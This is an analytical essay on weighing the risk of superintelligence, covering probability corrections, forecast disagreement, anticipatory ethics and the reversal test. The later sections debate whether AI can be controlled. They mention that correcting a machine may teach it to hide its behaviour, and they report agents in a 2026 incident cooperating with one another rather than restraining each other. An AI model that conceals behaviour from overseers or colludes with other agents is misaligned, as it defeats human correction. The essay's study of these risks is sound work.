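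The safety argument for the accelerator had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions of the same kind, but even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year. A flaw in a safety argument is a reason to trust the argument less, but it doesn't show that the danger is real.

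The formula's weakness is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is in the accelerator case. Setting it at 1 in a million lowers the total to about two in a billion, while setting it at 1 in 10 raises the total to about 1 in 10,000, so the answer depends almost entirely on a guess. They reply that anyone who wants to rely on a very low value should argue for it. They also use something like Hansson's test of alternative effects to explain why this requirement doesn't forbid harmless actions such as dropping a pencil, which seems no more likely to destroy the world than not dropping it.

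The correction is most useful when someone is nearly certain. Suppose a sceptic argues that superintelligence is impossible. If we allow a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5%, which is far from zero. The same reasoning applies to someone who argues that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. If there is a 10% chance that this argument is flawed, and a 20% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone even if it is, the overall probability falls from 100% to 92%.

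Correcting for the chance that the argument is flawed could raise or lower a middling estimate such as Carlsmith's 5%. Ord and colleagues think this correction matters little for such estimates, which is right if a flaw is unlikely. But a six-step argument about the next half-century may well have a 30% chance of a serious flaw. The overall estimate would then fall to 3.8% if the risk given a flaw is 1%, or rise to 9.5% if it is 20%.

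Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments for the same conclusion, because a disaster could then happen only if every argument failed. They praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for arguing both that any tiny black holes would evaporate and that, even if they didn't, the existence of long-lived stars showed they were not dangerous. People assessing superintelligence rarely have arguments as independent as these, since most arguments for danger or safety share assumptions about what the machines would be like.

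### Refusing to give a probability

Some philosophers think nobody should have given the numbers that these corrections adjust. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they know only what is possible. Writing with climate forecasts in mind, Betz holds that we understand some systems too poorly to give reliable probabilities. He proposes that forecasters then state only which outcomes nobody has ruled out. They can still distinguish outcomes they have shown to be consistent with present knowledge from those they have merely failed to exclude.

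A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) compares a statistician who has flipped a coin a hundred times with a pundit who knows nothing about two obscure sports teams. Both say 50:50. The statistician has good evidence for that figure, while the pundit just has no evidence for a different one. A reader who sees only the percentages can't tell which is better supported, and may have the same difficulty comparing Carlsmith's 40% with an insurer's 40%.

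Betz's method would allow an assessor to say that nobody has ruled out either that superintelligence will arrive by 2035 or that people will never build it. This is honest and more modest than predicting a date, but a government couldn't use it to distinguish a serious danger from a remote one or to determine what the worst case is.

Curry (2019), also writing about climate forecasts, discusses imprecise probabilities as a compromise. Instead of saying 5%, an assessor might say "between 1% and 40%". Curry points out that this requires credible upper and lower bounds. Carlsmith got his range of 1% to 40% by varying his own guesses, so it indicates how unsure he was, but the true risk may lie outside it.

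The usual reply to people who refuse to give numbers is that they can't avoid probabilities when they act. Carlsmith writes that our actions "will often express 'bets'" about the future even if we never make a forecast. In the earlier example, a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $200 million of damage, so it is worth taking if the chance of that damage is above 0.5%. A government that refuses to spend the money because it won't estimate probabilities is acting as if the chance were below 0.5%.

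This reply is persuasive, but it establishes less than people sometimes claim. The decision implies only that the government puts the chance on one side of a threshold, and its estimate could be 0.4% or one in a billion. Even the threshold assumes that the government is comparing expected costs and benefits. It might have refused because it had better uses for $1 million or doubted that the measure would work. Someone who follows Betz can therefore act without a precise probability, but still has to explain why the action is sensible across the outcomes that nobody has ruled out.

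Carlsmith's other reason for using numbers, that they reveal disagreements, may be better. Two people who both call the risk "significant" may not notice that one means 1% and the other 50%. Rough numbers with stated ranges would make the difference clear, as long as readers don't mistake them for measurements.

### The spread of forecasts in late 2026

Recent forecasts of advanced AI differ by more than twenty years. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave much earlier dates in July than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given in the spring. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, who have unusually good records on near-term questions.

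| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Jack Clark | AI builds its successor without people | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| The institute's superforecasters | AGI by its definition, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| The institute's experts | The same | 2050 |

These forecasts concern different events, so averaging them would be meaningless. Some of the spread comes from definitions, since an AI system could count as "weakly general" long before it outperformed most top professionals in every office job. But definitions probably don't explain all of it, because people also disagree about whether recent progress will continue. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

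Even when forecasters mean the same event, combining their estimates into a single figure can hide the disagreement a decision-maker most needs to know about. If one forecaster gives superintelligence an 80% chance by 2040 and another gives it 2%, their average is 41%, which neither believes. A government would learn more from asking why they disagree and whether any evidence in the next year or two could show whose estimate was closer.

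A median date can also mislead people who accept it completely. Suppose a government wants a regulator in place before AGI arrives, and setting it up will take six years. An official who reads "2047" might decide to begin in 2041. But the superforecasters thought AGI had an even chance of arriving by 2047, assuming it arrives this century. On that assumption, the official's plan has about an even chance of being too late. How early to begin depends on how much worse it would be to have the regulator ten years late than ten years early, and no forecast can settle that.

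## Finding the moral issues when morals may change

Before a technology becomes a product, no users can point out its moral problems, so an ethicist has to work out what people would have reason to complain about. This is harder if the technology would also change what people consider right and wrong.

### Brey's three levels

Brey designed his method, "anticipatory technology ethics", for technologies still in research and development. An ethicist who uses it looks for issues at the levels of technology, artefact and application. A technology, in Brey's sense, is a collection of related techniques, such as those for splitting and fusing atomic nuclei. An artefact is something people make with the techniques, such as a reactor or a bomb. An application is a particular way of using an artefact.

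Issues at the technology level arise in nearly every version of the technology. Genetic engineering alters DNA whatever the product, so people could ask very early whether this was wrong in itself. Issues at the artefact level come from a type of device, such as smartphones, which store and pass on their users' location. At the application level, the ethicist considers what people use a device for, what side effects it has on them, and whether it infringes the rights of anyone else, such as the neighbours of a noisy power plant. Brey warns that the most general issues aren't necessarily the most important. Nuclear weapons probably raise more serious problems than any that are common to all nuclear technology.

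Each level needs its own sources. Engineers know best what the techniques are and how they may develop. To forecast artefacts and applications, ethicists should first read existing forecasts and then consult a wider group that includes historians, sociologists and marketing experts. They should consider how the techniques might combine with others, who would want the result and whether anyone could supply it. Company plans and even science fiction can suggest possibilities, but someone should then check whether they are feasible. Ethicists may also have to make their own forecasts, because ordinary ones can miss what matters morally, such as how people might abuse a brain implant meant for psychiatric patients.

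In the identification stage, the ethicist compares these forecasts with a checklist of values under four headings: harms and risks, rights, justice, and well-being and the common good. An earlier checklist by Hansson and Elin Palm had only nine items, and Brey objected that it left out autonomy, dignity and informed consent. To apply a value, the ethicist states the conditions people need in order to have it. Information privacy, for instance, requires that people can control who sees information about them, so the ethicist checks whether a planned system would let them. Every checklist is incomplete, and few would prompt anyone to ask whether robots should have rights. Brey therefore also recommends reading the literature and drawing on the values of the people affected.

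In the evaluation stage, the ethicist considers how serious each issue is, how likely it is to become significant, and which values conflict. The results can help designers change the product or governments regulate it.

### A superhuman adviser to a government

Suppose a company offers a government an AI system that gives better policy advice than any human expert. Ministers would still make the decisions. The table lists one issue at each level.

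| Level | Feature | What the value requires | Issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system reasons better than any expert | Accountability: ministers can explain their decisions, and others can judge the explanation | Sometimes nobody can tell whether the advice is good |
| Artefact | The company runs the system and updates it remotely | Democratic control: elected politicians can detect and reverse a change in how the system advises | The advice to every ministry could change overnight |
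| Application | Officials use it to write the rules for disability benefits | Fair treatment: claimants can find out why a rule excludes them and challenge it | Claimants may get no reason that they or a court can assess |

Brey's advice to ask engineers about the technology level helps little here, because no engineer knows how such a system would work. The first issue follows almost entirely from the definition, but it may arise less often than the definition implies, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. An official who could never have found a flaw in the tax code might see it at once if the system pointed it out.

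The evaluation stage shows that the first of the three issues is the hardest to deal with. To remove it, ministers would have to ignore any advice that people couldn't check, and so give up much of what made the system worth buying. The government could avoid the second issue by running its own copy of the system, and a law could address the third by requiring intelligible reasons for benefit rules.

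An ethicist might stop at the technology level, where it seems possible to reach conclusions without forecasting anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* criticizes much of the theory of existential risk from AI for doing this. According to some of its supporters, a superintelligence will end human life unless some profound discovery comes first, and we can know this without knowing anything about the world in which people will deploy it. The article objects that this ignores the other systems a technology has to interact with and the unpredictable ways in which people put it to new uses. The objection also applies to some extent to general arguments about the adviser, whose effect on accountability would depend heavily on parliaments, courts and newspapers. But general arguments can sometimes succeed, as Brey's example of radioactive waste shows.

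### Using the method in practice

Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *From speculation to reality*, describe how the European research project TechEthos used Brey's method to study climate engineering, neurotechnologies and digital extended reality, which includes virtual reality. They found it hard to apply his three levels consistently to such different technologies. Brey had noticed a similar problem, since an industrial robot could count either as an application of service robots or as a separate type. Umbrello and colleagues replaced his levels with a longer series that runs from families of technologies down to individual cases of use. For example, climate engineering is a family, carbon capture and storage is a technology within it, and direct air capture is a technique that a company might use at a particular site.

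Umbrello and colleagues also thought that the method relied too much on experts, made too little use of foresight, said too little about how far ahead to look and concentrated on harms. Their revised procedure has six steps:

1. Describe the objects, techniques and uses.
2. Examine the philosophical questions behind them, such as whether material reality is preferable to virtual reality.
3. Identify the values at stake.
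4. Study the stories through which people understand the technology, such as "the rich get richer, the poor get poorer".
5. Use those stories in talking to the people involved.
6. Turn the results into questions for designers, such as who profits if a device changes its users' behaviour.

The fourth step could well turn up something a checklist would miss. People who hear about the adviser might think of stories in which a wise servant ends up ruling the house. Such stories aren't evidence that the adviser will do the same, but they may explain why some people would distrust it however good its advice was.

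Umbrello and colleagues propose a more doubtful change, which is to consider "plausible" futures (roughly, those that are internally coherent) instead of likely ones. They point out that a claim about likelihood raises the question "according to whom?" This is a good question, but an assessor can answer it by naming the forecasters and giving their evidence. Coherent stories are enough for finding issues, but a government deciding which of them to spend money on still needs rough probabilities.

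### Nordmann's missing standpoint

Brey's checklist uses values that are widely accepted in society and in ethics today. But the adviser might have its greatest effects forty years after a government installed it, when people might care about different things.

Nordmann argues that there is no good position from which to judge such a future. One option is to assume that human nature never changes and that people will therefore always need, for example, to govern themselves. He thinks history makes this implausible and that it rests on an unjustified metaphysical assumption. Another is to treat the status quo as the standard, although the question is about a world in which it no longer holds. A third is to decide for later people what is good for them, which is paternalistic. A fourth is not to judge at all and to trust that the future will result from people's own reasonable choices. Nordmann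 allows that there may be other options.

He also doubts that we can say what a better human species would be like. We can easily imagine playing the piano as well as Glenn Gould, but nobody can say whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi. He suggests that a crowd of Gandhis might start fighting each other. Enthusiasts therefore treat a person as a set of separate functions that engineers could improve.

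The charge of paternalism seems hasty. A government that rejects the adviser also affects how its citizens' grandchildren will live, so it can't avoid deciding for them. It can at least prefer decisions that those grandchildren could reverse. A judge also doesn't need to assume that human nature is fixed in every respect, only that later people will probably still object to a few things, such as being tortured or starved. Nordmann's argument has little force against warnings of extinction, because there would be no later people to disagree with us. It is much stronger against confident verdicts on how people would live if technology had transformed them.

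Nordmann recommends replacing the question "What will the future bring?" with "Why should we accept this promise now?" We can then ask how credible the promise is, whether it would solve a problem that people acknowledge, what it implies is wrong with the present and why it requires us to change. We would have to start from our own values in answering, knowing that others may not share them. Nanowerk's *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009) reports that Nordmann and Rip took a similar approach to mind-reading implants, pointing out that scientists knew little about how a brain would react to an implant or where in the brain to look for a thought.

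These questions are also useful for the adviser. A company might promise that its system would rescue policy from foolish politicians, which implies that bad policy comes mainly from a lack of intelligence. Some of it does, but governments also fail to build houses because homeowners vote against new housing, and better advice won't change what those voters want. A minister could reach this conclusion without knowing what morals will be like in 2066.

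But accepting a promise now has effects later. If the adviser worked and was hard to remove, the minister would have made an important decision about 2066, whether or not anyone had thought about it. Several philosophers have therefore tried to study moral change instead of avoiding it.

### Patterns in old arguments

In 2007, Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip noticed that people argue about new technologies in much the same way each time. Most of our morals are habits that we hardly notice, and we start to discuss them only when something disturbs them, as new technologies often do. Supporters usually begin the debate by promising benefits. Critics then question whether the benefits will arrive, whether they outweigh the drawbacks and whether they are benefits at all. For instance, many deaf people disputed that implants to restore hearing would improve their lives. If this doesn't settle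 the matter, people appeal to rights, to the fair distribution of benefits and risks, or to ideas about what makes a good life.

Some of the moves concern novelty. Promoters first call a technology revolutionary to attract money. When critics reply that something so new could have unknown dangers, the promoters say it isn't new. They may defend an artificial adviser to ministers, for example, by pointing out that ministers have always relied on advisers whom nobody elected. Critics can reply that this may equally be a reason to worry about the human advisers.

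Other arguments concern moral change itself. Promoters say people will get used to the technology, as they did to the contraceptive pill and in vitro fertilization. Critics reply that getting used to it is the danger, because each step makes a worse one easier to accept.

An assessor can use these patterns to predict much of the debate about the adviser and to notice if one side's usual arguments are missing. The patterns don't show which side is right, since people can repeat a good argument as often as a bad one. They could also lead the assessor to overlook a new argument.

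### Technomoral scenarios

*Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (2010), by Boenink, Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding, uses these patterns to build scenarios. Many ways of anticipating a technology's impact concentrate on "hard" effects that people can measure, such as those on health and safety, but this article focuses more on "soft" ones, such as changes in people's responsibilities, norms and identities. Swierstra argues in *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts* that soft effects are morally ambiguous because technology and morality shape each other. According to a page about a related research project at 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, ordinary scenarios treat moral beliefs as if technology couldn't affect them and tend to leave out disagreement.

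Brey summarizes the three steps of writing a technomoral scenario. The writers first describe the technology and the current moral beliefs, practices and regulations that bear on it. They then use the patterns to work out what people will promise, what others will object to and how each side will reply. The debate may also affect how the technology develops. Finally, the writers judge which resolution of the debate is most plausible and describe how it would change the morals described in the first step.

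Their own scenario is about molecular medicine and experiments on people in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030. They started from existing moral practices around such experiments, considered the disputes molecular medicine might cause, and projected several changes in those practices.

For the adviser, the first step would include the belief that ministers are responsible for their decisions. In the second, a minister might ignore the system's advice about a flood, and people might die. Some would demand that ministers follow the advice, and others would reply that voters had elected the minister, not the system. In the third, parliament might compromise by letting ministers reject the advice if they published their reasons. Few ministers would risk doing so. After twenty years, people might see a minister who rejected the advice much as we see a doctor who ignores a test result. "Responsible"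 would then mean something closer to "obedient", although nobody had argued for that change.

Such a scenario can show how one moral belief might lead to another, but it is unlikely to be right in detail. If it includes five disputes, each with a 70% chance of ending as predicted, the chance that all five do is only about 17%. One way to test whether people can make such predictions is to look at the past. *Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies* describes a plan to pair each scenario with a historical case of a related technology.

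Brey's more basic objection is that the method predicts which issues people will argue about, not which ones they ought to argue about. People may miss a serious issue because the technology is too complicated, as could easily happen with the remote updates in the adviser example. They may also argue fiercely because of a misunderstanding. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a technomoral scenario as a complete ethical assessment. But Boenink and her co-authors aimed only to help policymakers prepare for controversies, and for that purpose a controversy based on a mistake matters too.

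### Mapping values and concepts

A scenario follows one path, but values could change in many ways. In 2021, Danaher proposed "axiological futurism", the systematic study of the values that future societies might hold (axiology is the study of value). He wanted to map a range of possibilities instead of predicting a single outcome. In his sketch of such a map, a society's values depend largely on whether it relies mainly on individuals, groups or machines to solve its problems.

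An assessor could use a map like this to check whether a verdict depends on one set of values. A society that valued individual judgement would probably dislike the adviser, while one that cared mostly about security might welcome it. Both would presumably object if the company secretly changed the advice to favour its shareholders, so that objection is safer to act on now than a general complaint about dependence on machines. The check is limited because someone can always imagine a society that would object to nothing.

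Technologies can also unsettle the concepts people use to express their values. Before mechanical ventilators, a person whose breathing had stopped for good was soon dead by any standard. Ventilators could keep the heart beating in a patient whose brain had stopped working, so doctors had to decide whether such a patient was alive. The philosopher Guido Löhr argues that we should focus less on whether a single concept has changed and more on its connections with other concepts. Calling someone "dead" mattered because of what people inferred from it, such as that doctors could stop treatment and relatives could hold a funeral.

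The adviser might affect the word "decide" in a similar way. We usually infer from "the minister decided" that the minister had reasons, could have chosen otherwise and should take the blame if things go wrong. If ministers nearly always accepted advice they didn't understand, we might still infer that they should take the blame, but not that they had reasons. This is a problem for Brey's checklist, because an ethicist can't state what accountability requires without knowing which of these inferences to keep. It may be better to report the problem than to avoid it by choosing a definition.

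### Whether later approval counts

Suppose these methods worked, and we knew that 80% of people in 2066 would approve of the adviser. That wouldn't show that today's objections are prejudices, because people also get used to bad things. Those who have lived under surveillance for decades may no longer mind it, partly because minding would do them no good.

Approval can even rise without anyone changing their mind. For example, 30% of the population might approve when the system arrives. Over the following decades, 40% of the population might die and be replaced by young people who grew up with it, 95% of whom approve. If the older people who died held the same mix of opinions as the rest, overall approval would now be 56%.

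To tell an improvement from an adaptation, we have to look at why people approve. Their approval counts in favour of the technology if they have learned something that would have moved the original critics. Many people objected to in vitro fertilization before the first birth in 1978, and some feared that the children would be unhealthy or unloved. Millions of ordinary families have since provided evidence against those fears that the critics could not have had at the time. This evidence doesn't answer those who object to the destruction of embryos, and many still do. Approval is weaker evidence if people have forgotten what the alternative was like, depend on the technology too much to give it up, or get most of their information from its owner. All three might be true of the adviser, which could also influence the government's decision about whether to keep it.

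The same doubts apply to present opinion. Our dislike of the adviser may also be an adaptation, in this case to a world in which only people have ever governed. A predicted change of mind therefore doesn't settle which opinion is right, but we can use it to identify which of our objections are likely to fade. People should act on the good objections while they still find them convincing.

The Dutch Embryo Act prohibited creating embryos for research but required a review after five years to see whether moral views had changed. A government could put a similar clause in its contract for the adviser. By the time of the review, though, the reviewers would have worked with the system for five years, which may have influenced their judgment. It would help if the critics wrote down in advance what evidence would answer their objections, and if the government kept some officials who could still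 do the work without the system.

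## Weighing the good against the bad

By this stage an assessor may have a long list of possible good and bad effects, with rough probabilities for a few of them. To reach a verdict, the assessor needs a rule for weighing them, and people who agree about every effect can still disagree about the rule.

### The expected-value threshold

Economists usually compare options by expected value, as in the earlier example of a $1 million precaution against $200 million of damage. More generally, people who pay for a precaution give up its cost, *C*, for certain. If it would prevent a loss *L* that will otherwise occur with probability *p*, they save *p* × *L* on average, so it is worth paying for if

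*p* × *L* > *C*, which means *p* > *C*/*L*

If a loss would be 1,000 times the cost of preventing it, prevention is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is above 0.1%. For example, a town might spend $1 million on a flood barrier that would prevent $1 billion of damage. Few people would object to this reasoning, because engineers can use river records to judge roughly whether the chance of such a flood is above 0.1%.

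If the loss is a billion times the cost, the threshold falls to one in a billion. At that ratio, the $1 million would have to prevent a loss of $1 quadrillion, several years of the world's economic output. No records could show whether an unprecedented disaster has a probability above one in a billion. A campaigner who wants the money can also lower the threshold as far as needed by describing a worse disaster. Including future generations, for example, might multiply the loss by 1,000 and lower the threshold to one in a trillion.

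With probabilities this small, the precaution's side effects could easily change whether it is worth taking. If it has a probability *q* of causing the same loss, it is worth taking only if *p* − *q* > *C*/*L*. When *p* is two in a billion, the precaution is worth taking if *q* is zero but not if *q* is also two in a billion, and nobody can tell these cases apart.

One way to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses is to ignore every probability below some limit, such as one in a million. But someone who faced a million independent risks just below that limit would ignore them all, despite having about a 63% chance of suffering at least one of the losses. It seems better to ask what evidence supports each probability, and to give little weight to a figure that somebody produced only to multiply it by an enormous loss.

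Most arguments about superintelligence don't depend on such tiny probabilities. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about 5% would justify any effective precaution whose drawbacks were less than a twentieth as bad as the loss it would prevent.

### Precautionary rules

Jonas thought some stakes were too high for this kind of calculation. When a technology could be disastrous, he wanted people to give the bad prognosis priority over the good one. He argued that people have no right to gamble with the existence of humanity, as they may with what is theirs, and that humanity must avoid the greatest evil but can live without the greatest good. He made an exception for leaders who take an enormous risk to escape something even worse, but not for those who take one to make life better.

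The rule has no threshold, so it is even easier to exploit with an invented disaster. It also gives no clear answer when every option has a bad prognosis. For example, a world that never builds superintelligence might suffer a pandemic that a superintelligence could have stopped.

In 2007, the philosophers John Weckert and James Moor dealt with invented disasters by limiting precaution to credible threats. Roache objected that this made their rule less cautious in some cases than the cost-benefit analysis it was supposed to improve on. Under cost-benefit analysis, a very unlikely outcome can justify preparation if it would be bad enough, even when it isn't credible enough to count under their rule.

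Her objection succeeds if "credible" means "fairly likely". But an improbable threat can still be credible. A large asteroid is very unlikely to hit the Earth this century, but astronomers know that such asteroids exist and geologists have found craters from earlier impacts. If "credible" means "supported by evidence like this", the rule mainly excludes the invented disasters that cause problems for expected value calculations. It would still exclude real dangers for which nobody has evidence yet, and a technology that doesn't exist may well have such dangers.

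### The reversal test

People may also weigh effects badly because they are used to things as they are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call an irrational preference for the existing state "status quo bias". They cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered everyone the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with the reliable supply, 60% kept what they had and 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58% kept the less reliable service and 6% chose the more reliable one.

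Bostrom and Ord propose a way to detect this bias. Suppose doctors had a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Some people think the consequences would be bad on balance, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord would ask them whether it would be good to lower everyone's intelligence instead. Nearly all of them would say no, so they must think the present level is better than one slightly higher or slightly lower. Very few levels can be better than those on either side, and it would be a coincidence if ours were one of them. Those who reject both changes have to explain why, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

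People who oppose changing a human trait in either direction can sometimes give a good reason to leave it as it is. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes and alter their buildings. Evolution may also have found the best value already, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. Bostrom and Ord don't think the evolutionary explanation works for intelligence. Bigger brains needed more food when food was scarce, and they made birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in much of the world and surgeons can perform caesareans.

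They add a "double reversal test", in which a chemical gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the damage, and most people would accept it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and everyone will become more intelligent than before unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would poison the water to prevent this. If people should welcome the extra intelligence in this case, it is hard to see why they should reject the same increase when the water was never poisoned.

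### Whether the test is fair

Nordmann thinks the reversal test offers a false choice between believing that human intelligence can't be improved and endorsing enhancement. He also accuses Bostrom and Ord of reversing the burden of proof. He thinks those who want people to prepare for an unknowable future should produce the evidence, but under the test, those who decline to do so must show that they aren't biased.

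The first charge mostly fails. Bostrom and Ord explicitly allow people to reject both changes without claiming that the present level is the best, for example because the transition would be too burdensome. Nordmann concedes in a footnote that the charge doesn't straightforwardly apply to the double test, but he thinks the test shows even more clearly that enthusiasts treat a person as a set of separate functions. He may be right that nobody could raise a person's intelligence without changing anything else about them. If he is, philosophers have a reason to describe the change more fully before applying the test, but not to abandon the test.

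Whether the second charge holds depends on who has to answer the test. It is fair to ask for reasons from someone who claims that enhancement would have bad consequences, but not from someone who has made no such claim and says only that it is too early to judge. Nordmann would be right to object if enthusiasts used the test to demand attention or money for enhancement, because the test assumes that a safe method exists. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognize, and that they overlooked a way to meet its burden of proof.

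The reversal test is of little help in deciding whether to build superintelligence. Bostrom and Ord accept that it is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of possible levels is more likely to contain an optimum. Someone can reasonably think that slightly better AI would be an improvement and superintelligence would be a disaster.

The reversal test is more useful for judging the pace of AI research. Anyone who thinks that both faster and slower progress would be worse should explain why the present pace, which depends heavily on competition between companies, happens to be the best. They might answer that any attempt to slow research would drive it into secrecy, but that is an argument about the harm done by changing the pace, and it needs its own evidence.

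### Hypothetical retrospection

Hansson's *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007) offers a method for making decisions under uncertainty. The decision-maker imagines that one possible future has happened and looks back at the decision, using present values and considering what was known when it was made. The decision-maker repeats this for other possible futures and chooses an option that would be defensible in all of them.

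Being able to defend a decision later is different from not regretting it. Suppose a health minister buys vaccine for an epidemic that never comes. The minister may wish the money had gone elsewhere but can still defend the purchase, because an epidemic was a real possibility. If a minister bought no vaccine because a report put the chance of an epidemic at one in a billion, and the epidemic came, that decision would be harder to defend. As Hansson points out, when an accident happens, we have a reason to reconsider whether we were justified in thinking it so improbable.

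The method also makes people think about who bears a risk. A chemical plant might save a million customers $10 each while exposing one village to a small chance of a deadly leak. The total benefit could exceed the expected harm, but after a leak the owners would have to explain why the villagers had to bear the risk for other people's savings. The total benefit would be a weak justification if the villagers gained nothing and nobody had asked them.

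When no option is defensible in every future, Hansson favours the one whose most serious moral failing is smallest. But people can disagree about what counts as a failing. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) adapts the method for software that runs an imaginary library, and considers two moral theories for it. One forbids certain actions, and the other judges actions by how much good they do for the greatest number of people. Supporters of these theories could look back on the same decision and reach opposite conclusions, so people who use the method to organize a moral argument still have to make the argument themselves.

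### Bostrom's case for caution

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. He argued that a superintelligence could easily destroy us, and so recommended caution. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, reads him as urging people to delay human-level AI until they know how to control what comes after it. Brundage quotes a more general principle from *Superintelligence*: society should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten human survival, and speed up those that reduce such threats. He finds this hard to disagree with, but complains that Bostrom says little about which technologies belong in each group or how to change their speed.

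The case for delay is much stronger if future generations count. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if they do, even a very long delay can be worthwhile as long as it makes extinction less likely. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years and each year is equally valuable. A delay of 1,000 years would sacrifice at most a millionth of that value, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. This assumes that the delay makes superintelligence safer and that nothing else destroys humanity in the meantime.

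### Agar's case for going ahead

Agar thinks Bostrom confuses two claims. One is that we could do little to stop a superintelligence that wanted to exterminate us. The other is that progress in AI is likely to produce one. Bostrom's examples support only the first, and Agar thinks the second is probably false because we can expect to solve the problem of control.

He compares this problem to making better batteries. The best electric car of 2015 could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Engineers didn't yet know how to reach 600, but they could expect to get there by continuing the same kind of work. Nobody had a similar reason to expect a live *Tyrannosaurus*, which would require time travel.

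Agar expects control to come from ordinary progress too, because machines will become able to act in the world only gradually. In 2011, IBM's Watson could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't plan a trip there. The first machines that form their own plans will probably be clumsy. If a cleaning robot starts ramming people, its makers will notice and reprogram it. They can correct each generation this way, much as parents correct a child, and the machines will also restrain one another. Agar thinks a delay would only postpone the solution. He accepts that some risk will remain, but he thinks the benefits justify it, just as a morning jog can be sensible even though it briefly raises the risk of a heart attack.

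The comparison with batteries leaves out timing. If a better battery arrives late, drivers make shorter trips for a while, but a method of control that arrives after the first superintelligence may be useless. Agar therefore needs a reason to expect the method to come first. Gradual progress would provide one, but a fast intelligence explosion would remove it. Correcting a machine's bad behaviour might also teach it to hide that behaviour.

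The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives some support to each side. People discovered the misbehaviour and could study it long before any AI system was beyond control, as Agar would have expected. But OpenAI's agents were not clumsy, and many of them cooperated instead of restraining one another.

### The cost of delay

People may also die because a technology is delayed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette, a common comparison.

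His simplest calculation counts only people who are already alive. They have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose that building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately. It then increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%

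This high threshold depends on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. It also depends on valuing the thousandth year of life as much as the first. Bostrom considers a version in which extra years gradually count for less. If the value of a life is proportional to its length to the power of 0.74, the curvature he takes from health economics, a rough calculation still puts the threshold at about 93%. With a power of 0.1, it would be about 30%.

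Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Waiting pays as long as it does more to lower the risk from AI than it costs in deaths from other causes. In his basic model, people should stop waiting when the risk reaches

(*m* − *n*) ÷ (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (2.5%), *n* is the death rate afterwards (0.07%), and *r* measures how fast the risk falls. The table shows the results of his formula for an initial risk of 50%.

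| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | About 9 years | 32% |
| 20% | About 7 years | 10% |
| 90% | Under 2 years | 1% |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary, so the longest delays come in between.

The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom gets his 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years people have left, which assumes they are equally likely to die in every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. With that figure, the best delay in the third row rises from about 7 years to nearly 13. The right answer is somewhere in between, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age.

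Bostrom's more detailed models allow safety research to speed up once human-level AI exists, since researchers can then test the actual system. In these models, the best course is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Bostrom therefore agrees with Agar that much of the solution will come from working on AI, but disagrees that delay is pointless. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive research to less careful countries, or require an oppressive system to enforce it. He is less worried about a leading company using up its lead to take precautions, although such leads now last only a few months.

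Much of Bostrom's apparent move from caution to haste comes from a change in whose interests he counts. The earlier argument rests mainly on the interests of future generations, which the later one leaves out. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a second analysis aimed at reducing existential risk but may never write it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier attempt to balance the same considerations, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept a higher risk.

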